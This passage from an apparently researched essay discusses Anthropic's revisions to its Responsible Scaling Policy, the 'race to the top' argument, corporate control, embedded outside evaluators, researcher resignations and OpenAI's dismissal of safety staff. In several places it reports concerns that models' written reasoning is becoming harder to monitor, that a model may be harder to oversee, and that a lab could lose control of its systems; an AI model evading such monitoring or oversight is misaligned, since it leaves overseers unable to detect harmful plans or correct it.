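Anthropic's most concrete pledge was its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. The policy grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company scales its AI faster than it can put the necessary protections in place.

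Anthropic lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026. On this one point they changed as follows.

| Version | In force from | On halting development |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic must pause training if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | 15 October 2024 | The commitment to pause remains |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | The old commitment is gone, and the safeguards that Anthropic can't achieve alone become recommendations to the industry |
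| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic makes clear that it is free to pause whenever it sees fit |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, calls version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update so far. Versions 3.2 and 3.3, from April and May 2026, made other changes.

Some critics think the weakening began earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it just before it had to meet the standard, which took effect that month.

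When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the result was still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, it said that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, it said that one company might be unable to achieve the higher levels of protection alone. According to the research organisation RAND, nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers, and doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

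Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing not to define the higher levels so loosely that it would meet them easily. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders must review the reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic also points out that the old policy worked in some respects, since it pushed staff to build better filters against weapons research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

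The problem with the third reason is that Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly this situation. A pledge to stop if the safeguards aren't ready is easy to keep while they are easy to build. Anthropic withdrew the pledge when it could see that the safeguards might soon be impossible to build, before it had to choose between stopping and breaking its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable.

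An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair point about the text, but the employee also conceded that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". One commenter replied that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Employees had said this in response to an older complaint, that Anthropic had broken its word about the frontier. They had answered that any such promise was vague, and that the scaling policy was the explicit commitment to hold the company to.

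That history damages trust more than either change does alone. When Anthropic was accused of breaking an informal promise, its staff defended it by pointing to a formal one, and the company later removed the central part of that formal promise. The policy produced real safeguards, but it failed as a guarantee of what Anthropic would do under pressure.

### The race argument

Anthropic replies that it would achieve little by stopping alone. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. His middle way is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, so that others have to compete with it on safety. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, and so rejects the view that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed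 odds.

According to this defence, a careful company lowers the risk if it develops the most powerful AI first, and may also lower it if it loses the race, provided that its rivals copy its safeguards. The objection to both claims is that one more competitor could make every company hurry.

An illustrative example shows how finely balanced this can be. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the careful company. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of leading, and the risk is then 6%. The other 70% of the time a rival leads, and the risk is 11% because the race is faster. The total is

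0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 11% = 1.8% + 7.7% = 9.5%

So joining helps. With eight billion people alive, half a percentage point is worth 40 million lives in expectation. Now suppose the faster race raises the risk under a rival to 12% instead of 11%:

0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 12% = 1.8% + 8.4% = 10.2%

Joining now causes an expected 16 million additional deaths. It saves lives in expectation only if the risk under a rival is above about 11.7%. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI to within a percentage point, so a person at Anthropic could sincerely believe that their work saves tens of millions of lives when it does the opposite.

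More generally, let *b* be the risk without the company, *p* its chance of leading, *c* the risk if it leads and *r* the risk if a rival does. Joining helps when

*p*(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*r* − *b*)

The formula also shows why a company that accepts the argument will tend to race harder. In the harmful example, raising the chance of leading from 30% to 40% lowers the total to 9.6%, so joining looks justified again. But if the extra effort makes the rivals hurry too, and *r* rises to 13%, the total returns to 10.2%. The same reasoning then gives the company a good argument for going a little faster, and this can repeat at every step.

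The race to the top is the claim that Anthropic's example lowers *r*, the risk under its rivals, by making them safer. If *r* falls to 9%, the total risk is 8.1%, and joining would help even if Anthropic never led. But Anthropic may be less careful than it thinks. With *r* at 11%, joining would be harmful if the risk under Anthropic were 8% instead of 6%.

### Evidence for the numbers

The effect on rivals is the easiest to study. Researchers could compare rivals' release dates, budgets and internal messages before and after Anthropic's launches. They could also find out how far Chinese developers have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race both by putting pressure on rivals and by giving Chinese developers models to distill. But Anthropic kept Claude private for most of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT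 that November anyway, so the race would have started without Anthropic. This is weaker evidence of how fast it would be going now.

The safety frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are Anthropic's best evidence that rivals imitate it. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of the company, agrees in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that it has probably improved some rivals' safety practices. But a rival can easily copy a framework, and if rivals follow Anthropic's good practices, they may also copy it when it weakens its own policy.

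To estimate the risk under Anthropic, outsiders would have to run the same safety tests at every company and count the incidents. CA23 describes Anthropic's models as obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. The four break-ins during Anthropic's security tests in 2026 suggest that the difference isn't enormous.

CA23 describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 predicts that this lead will be less than a month. Amodei thinks it would take an extra year or two of alignment research to reduce the risk greatly. If both are right, winning the race would give Anthropic less than a twelfth of the time it needs, and the rest would have to come from agreements with its competitors.

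No one can observe the risk in a world without Anthropic. Every company in the race can also justify itself with this argument, and each is likely to estimate that its own *c* is lower than everyone else's, though they can't all be right.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (posting as So8res, 2026) doesn't claim to know whether someone who can build a deadly technology more safely than others is right to do so. But he argues that whoever takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. In his view, Anthropic shouldn't treat the 10% in the example as fixed, because persuading governments to stop the race might do far more good than winning it.

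### How much does Anthropic sacrifice?

A company that uses the race argument should offer some proof that it is more careful than its rivals. Nathan Calvin of Encode challenged Anthropic on this in October 2026 with a list of nine complaints. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the new scaling policy. Calvin also objected to the remark "you can't do safety from second place", and to a leaked draft of a federal bill in which Anthropic proposed to override significant parts of state law.

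In a long reply, Amodei said the spending was ordinary business that dated from before his call to slow down, and that the policy changes were justified because the company needed flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the rest better, including the draft bill and a letter to Congress that had played down its models' break-ins. His November proposals leave the states much more freedom than the draft did. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money: supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, putting strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying the release of its model Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's list.

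The two lists are consistent, because Anthropic does spend money on safety but spends vastly more on staying ahead. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate reasons forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing for Anthropic's share sale to mean that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. About a month later, Amodei asked for a law to limit the same process. He can hold both positions because he wants the limit to apply to everyone, but investors are still funding a process he wants governments to restrain.

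Amodei did announce some limits that apply to Anthropic alone. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company will delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect these steps to cost much. Still, six weeks is longer than the lead CA23 expects Anthropic to have.

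### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He published his letter on 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December. He had left partly because he was no longer sure that "the world was better off because Anthropic existed", and hundreds of conversations with people outside the company strengthened his doubts.

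Zarkesh doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He believes that Anthropic chooses altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he thinks the problem arises from this. If employees are convinced that their company will do more good than its rivals, they come to see keeping it ahead as a moral duty, and they can justify compromising on safety to protect its position. He was disturbed by how much it took for Anthropic to make any decision that risked falling behind. One example he gives is the dropped pledge to pause. Another is Anthropic's decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what business customers ask its models. Anthropic then reversed that decision, and he attributes the reversal to competitive pressure.

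His most original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Anthropic justifies racing by saying that it can't trust others to lead, and that justification weakens if it comes to think better of OpenAI. Zarkesh believes that individuals are biased in a similar way, because people who have built their identity around doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He says he didn't recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, he had described the company's culture as a "hive mind" while he still worked there.

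A slowdown requires companies to trust each other, even with outside inspectors. Zarkesh called OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures a true olive branch. IT之家 reports that he criticised Amodei for giving the decision a single sentence in an essay, and that he wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to any shared limit and won't be able to tell them apart from its commercial interests.

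Anthropic's incentive to distrust OpenAI doesn't make its distrust mistaken. Amodei and his co-founders saw OpenAI agree to a safety demand and then sign a contract that undermined it. OpenAI later broke its promise of computing power for alignment research. Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons for its suspicion. His argument is stronger as a warning about how Anthropic's staff weigh new evidence than as proof that OpenAI deserves their trust.

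Zarkesh's prediction was soon tested, with a mixed result. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI on 4 December was the kind of reciprocity Zarkesh had feared wouldn't come. The reply also contained the kind of objection he had predicted, but Zarkesh himself had called OpenAI's measure only a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do. A sceptic would have written much the same reply whether honest or self-interested. A better test is whether Anthropic eventually accepts a limit that puts it at a disadvantage.

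Zarkesh gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices. He thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better, if its staff will question some of the beliefs that got it there.

### Who controls Anthropic

A pledge that a company can rewrite is only as reliable as the people who decide whether to rewrite it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its shares began trading on 19 November, describes how that power is divided between two groups.

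The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the other three directors. The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

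The special share pays no dividends, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The founders therefore keep their majority even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two limits on the share. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, public shareholders have 49.9% of the vote but practically no influence.

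Defenders say the arrangement protects Anthropic from investor pressure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, that protection lets the company pursue what it thinks is best for humanity. This is a real advantage, given what investors did at OpenAI in 2023. But it doesn't address Zarkesh's complaint about the founders' own convictions, which only the Trust can check.

It isn't clear how well the Trust could do so. One of its five seats is empty. The four trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker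 that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The Trust also works slowly and indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing denies the Trust any authority over strategy or daily management. Frazier found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule Amodei. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can stop a release itself.

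Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees hold a separate class of shares with votes on a few matters. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff may have a formal way to do something similar. That might protect the company from foolish trustees, but it would not help if founders and staff were making the same mistake, as Zarkesh believes they are. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check every condition.

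Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

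METR's access to daily work at Anthropic is the most useful of the company's recent concessions, because it doesn't require anyone to trust Amodei. Earlier evaluators mostly saw the models that a company chose to show them. People who can watch daily work could notice when staff ignore a safety rule, or when a model misbehaves before its release. They could also supply some of the missing evidence about how careful Anthropic is, especially if METR had the same access at Anthropic's rivals. METR seems willing to disagree with Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted that in October it questioned the method behind one of the company's risk reports, while agreeing that the risk was low.

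The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because an examiner works for a regulator that can fine a bank or shut it down, whereas METR can only publish. Six people who spend their days among Anthropic's staff may also come to share their assumptions, as Zarkesh says he did. If METR's staff warned that a model was too dangerous, they couldn't stop Anthropic from releasing it, but the public could at least find out about the warning.

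## Researchers who resigned, were dismissed or stayed

Before outside evaluators worked inside these companies, the public learned what happened there mostly from people who left. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In seven posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the first post had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI.

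### Coxon and his critics

Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt obliged to get there first. He called this a hubristic gamble that a private company had no business starting. In his view, trying to solve alignment quickly during a race would take extraordinary confidence that no better option existed. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more likely, but feared that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models.

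Companies usually play down this kind of resignation, but Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and four days after the resignation he published his call to slow the industry down. paddo concludes that the two sides never disagreed about the facts.

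Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said about their fears, but not everything he said about the company. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, while Coxon thought it was behaving irresponsibly. These views could both be true, because a company can do its best to win a race safely when the responsible choice would be to refuse to race.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job", according to Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). Reports of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. Either is too short to know a company's culture well, so Bremmer's objection weakens Coxon's description of Anthropic. It applies less to his description of OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years. Hubinger and Marks had also been at Anthropic far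 longer than he had.

Ben Goertzel, who has researched general AI for decades, made a more personal objection. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon entered the industry with his conclusions already formed, and was not an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his work. Goertzel thinks Coxon chose when to announce those conclusions, with a practised network ready to spread them. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the movement's largest donors, although Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is now "online gossip".

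Goertzel's evidence corrects the popular version of the story. But Coxon's posts don't mention when he began to worry, so he didn't mislead anyone about it there, and Goertzel himself finds the fear heartfelt. People who take a job to find out whether their fears are justified may learn something, even if they arrive suspicious. Coxon also reportedly left two months before his shares vested (became his to keep). That is an odd time to leave for someone who cares only about strategy, since he could have collected the money and spent it on the cause.

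If Coxon already feared superintelligence in 2022, he would have needed a good reason to spend the next three years helping to make models more powerful, and his posts don't give one. Goertzel's argument raises this problem, which is more awkward for Coxon than the question Goertzel asks.

Joe Benton left Anthropic about two weeks before Coxon did. He had worked under Hubinger on the safety team and was joining METR, the evaluator whose staff Anthropic let in that October. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He would consider it a win just to keep AI progress at its present pace. He thinks the technical means to do this could exist, but that antitrust law is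 an obstacle.

Benton moved mainly because outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems, or start explosive self-improvement, without the public hearing of it, and he doubts that politicians will limit what they can't see. He therefore wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near misses as well as accidents, and submit to independent checks. METR's work could provide some of this even if no more laws pass.

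### OpenAI's exit agreements

Goertzel reports that Coxon hopes to explain to the public what the next few years may look like, and that he cites the AI Futures Project as his inspiration. Daniel Kokotajlo founded that group after leaving OpenAI in April 2024. He had worked on governance there and had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached general AI. He had to be willing to give up most of what he owned in order to say so freely.

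OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. It gave departing employees papers to sign that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and forbade them to mention that promise. Anyone who refused could lose units that had already vested. Kelsey Piper revealed this in *Vox* in May 2024, and reported in a second article that OpenAI could also bar former employees from the sales where they cashed in their units. Some people had only seven days to sign.

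Kokotajlo refused to sign. He believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth, and the *New York Times* later valued his units at around $1.7 million. Such an agreement could work well because most people who leave a company have only mild complaints, and few would give up more than a million dollars to voice them. So until May 2024, the silence of OpenAI's former employees was very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

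Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back vested equity. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so this doesn't prove that he lied. But OpenAI didn't need to take anyone's equity if the threat was enough to keep people quiet.

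Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his units. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar promises and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

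In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to directors and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

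### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the attack independently. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust.

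On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in which each answered a different accusation.

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety had told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The letter says the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI made up the rules for it as it went along.

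Wang said OpenAI had accused her of getting into an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

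Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and detect harmful plans in it. This reasoning is one of the few ways to see what a model is doing, and the three warn that it is becoming less reliable. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed, worked with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

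All three deny leaking material to *The Information*, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own work. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but OpenAI had never asked them about one.

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had been thorough and had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement quoted in Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not name the policies or describe the information.

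Both accounts could be true. A researcher can break a rule about confidential information while doing honest safety work, especially if the rules are changing. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for not discussing former staff. But the researchers have made specific claims that records could confirm or refute. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access and messaged the executive, there should be records of both. For Korbak and Balesni, it would help to know what OpenAI's written rules allowed on the day and whether colleagues who shared similar material kept their jobs. Without an independent review, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair.

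The effect on the remaining staff is easier to judge because it doesn't depend on who is right. People who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell how to avoid it, so the safest course is to talk less to outsiders. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with safety organisations, which would help even if OpenAI's version is entirely accurate. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company.

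David Robinson's departure became public in the same week as the dismissals, although Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between them. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). After three and a half years, he was already one of the company's longest-serving employees. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI learns by trial and error, releasing models and repairing the safeguards when something goes wrong. He said this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He wants the rigour of a nuclear power station instead. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

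Robinson objects that AI companies still rely on trial and error even as their errors can do more harm. The method is reasonable for improving a chatbot, because users find faults that no laboratory test would, and most of those faults do little harm. The Hugging Face attack, one of his examples, supports his objection only in part, because it happened during testing and a slower launch would not have prevented it. However, the Chernobyl disaster began with a safety test, and nuclear engineers take as much care over tests as over normal operation.

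### Is it wrong to stay?

Hubinger and Marks stayed, though they seem at least as worried as Coxon, Benton and Robinson, who left. Their choices raise the question of whether it is acceptable to do this work while believing it could end in catastrophe.

Yoshua Bengio thinks most of the researchers who stayed at frontier AI companies should leave. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim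 that it must get there before the others. He thinks nobody is prepared to build such systems safely, so it matters little who does it first.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that he was joining the company to help shape Claude's character because he thought he could do some good there. He joined even though he thought that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might play an important part in that, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

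People often work to make an activity safer even though they would rather see it banned, so Carlsmith's position is less contradictory than it can sound. A doctor who thinks boxing should be illegal can still work at the ringside, because a boxer with a bleeding brain needs help either way. But boxing authorities generally won't allow a fight without a doctor, so the doctors who make each bout safer also make it possible to hold one. Bengio makes much the same complaint about safety teams. Their work is valuable if it mainly prevents disasters, but it may do harm if it mainly reassures customers and regulators so that the next model can come out sooner. A team that found a way to detect hidden dangers would do some of both, helping to prevent disasters and reassuring customers and regulators.

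The argument that someone worse would take the job is older than the AI industry. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research much more zealously. A utilitarian would probably tell him to accept. Williams thought this was the wrong answer because it treats George's deepest convictions as just one consideration among many, when they are what make his actions his own. Benton describes safety researchers at AI companies as facing almost the same dilemma: they can stop and be replaced by less conscientious people, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

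Even for someone who disagrees with Williams, the defence works only under certain conditions. George does some good because he would work slowly. A pretraining researcher who stays at Anthropic and works hard to keep it ahead isn't slowing anything down, so they have to rely on the race argument that the world is safer if Anthropic wins, which depends on uncertain estimates. A safety researcher has a better case, since a less careful replacement would plausibly do worse safety work.

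People also tend to use the argument from replacement selectively. They discount their contribution to the danger because somebody else would have made it, but they still count their contribution to safety. This is consistent only if their replacement would be about as good at building AI but worse at making it safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team of 100 safety researchers cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives in expectation, or 800,000 per researcher. If a new recruit would do 90% as well as the person who left, staying saves 80,000 lives. That is still an enormous number, but it is a tenth of the figure a researcher might quote when defending the job.

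The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which came out of the effective altruism movement, also says that whether to work at a frontier AI company depends on the job. Goertzel summarises its advice as telling bright young people to join the leading companies and change them from within, but the 2025 version of its career review of these companies was more guarded. In it, the charity recommended some roles in safety, security and policy to people who suit them, but warned that work on making models more capable could do substantial harm. Coxon did that second kind of work, and so is a poor example of someone following the charity's advice.

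Another reason to stay is to warn from inside, and in September 2026 it was a good one. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and whose reply drew more than 42 million views, was harder to dismiss than Coxon, whom many readers could have seen as a disgruntled young man who had barely started. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, according to Nolan. But this reason for staying depends on what a company lets its staff do. OpenAI's exit agreements weakened it, and the October dismissals will too if they frighten people into silence, because someone who stays in order to speak up and then doesn't dare to has lost the justification for staying.

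Benton took a middle course by joining METR, where he can keep studying frontier AI without helping to advance it. This partly answers Bengio's point about access to information. But METR sees only what companies agree to show it, so it still needs allies among their staff.

### One person or many

One person who quits barely slows a company down. If one of 1,000 equally productive researchers working on more capable models leaves, and the replacement is 90% as good, the company loses 0.01% of its capacity. If 300 leave together and the company can find only 100 replacements of that quality, it loses 21%, or 0.07% for each person who left, seven times as much as when one person leaves alone. Similarly, a promoter can easily replace one ringside doctor who refuses to work, but couldn't hold the fight if they all refused.

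An employee may be right that leaving alone would change nothing, even if employees acting together could change a company's decisions. OpenAI's staff stopped the plan to sell its technology to rival governments by threatening to quit, and they brought Altman back the same way. Bengio's advice is much more persuasive as a plan for thousands of people than as a demand on one, so it makes sense that he addressed his letter to the whole profession.

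If only the most worried people follow it, though, the result could be worse than if nobody did. In a group of 100 employees, 20 might object to a reckless release. If 15 of them resign beforehand, on separate days and for separate reasons, only five objectors remain among 85 people, or about 6%. The company is then easier to lead in the wrong direction, and too few objectors are left to threaten a walkout. This is a serious argument against leaving quietly, but a public resignation makes up for some of the loss. Coxon's departure can't have delayed Anthropic's training runs, but it led two of the company's senior researchers to say publicly how frightened they were, and it may have hastened Amodei's essay.

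As AI systems do more of the research, a company can keep going with fewer people, so staff may lose the power that comes from threatening to quit. Anyone hoping to use that threat collectively has a reason to do so soon.

### Pay and shares

People who get rich from a job are bad judges of whether they should be doing it. Shares in an AI company make the bias worse than a salary would, because they rise in value when the company pulls ahead, and a worried employee is supposed to be unsure whether it should. Shares also tend to vest in instalments over several years. Waiting two months for the next instalment always looks sensible, since one person's work adds so little to the risk in that time, but the same reasoning applies to the instalment after that.

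Benton points out that Hubinger worked on these problems for years before language models made anyone rich. That is good evidence that money didn't create Hubinger's fear, but it doesn't show whether money affects the decision to stay, which is the judgement that owning shares would be most likely to distort.

People who leave have biases too, and money isn't the only source of bias. Bengio spent years playing down the danger while he was a professor, and he says he did so because he loved the work and couldn't face the thought that it might do harm. Zarkesh described similar motivated reasoning at Anthropic. Bengio now runs LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and his letter asks readers to join efforts like his. That gives him an interest in their resigning,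 though a much smaller one than a company has in their staying. People who resign publicly can also win a lot of attention and admiration, as Coxon did.

An employee can reduce the bias by selling shares or giving them away, and writing down in advance what would justify leaving. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. He left in December 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up the attempt. Hardly any of his colleagues followed him, although many had joined for the same reason. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of its promise to pause had a similar reason to reconsider when the company withdrew that promise in February 2026.

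## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and AI companies' military work

Like George the chemist, a company can face a choice between doing work it objects to and letting a rival do it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Within two days President Trump had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Claude, and OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Some critics thought Anthropic should never have worked for the military. Others thought a private company should not tell an elected government what it could do.

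### The two excluded uses

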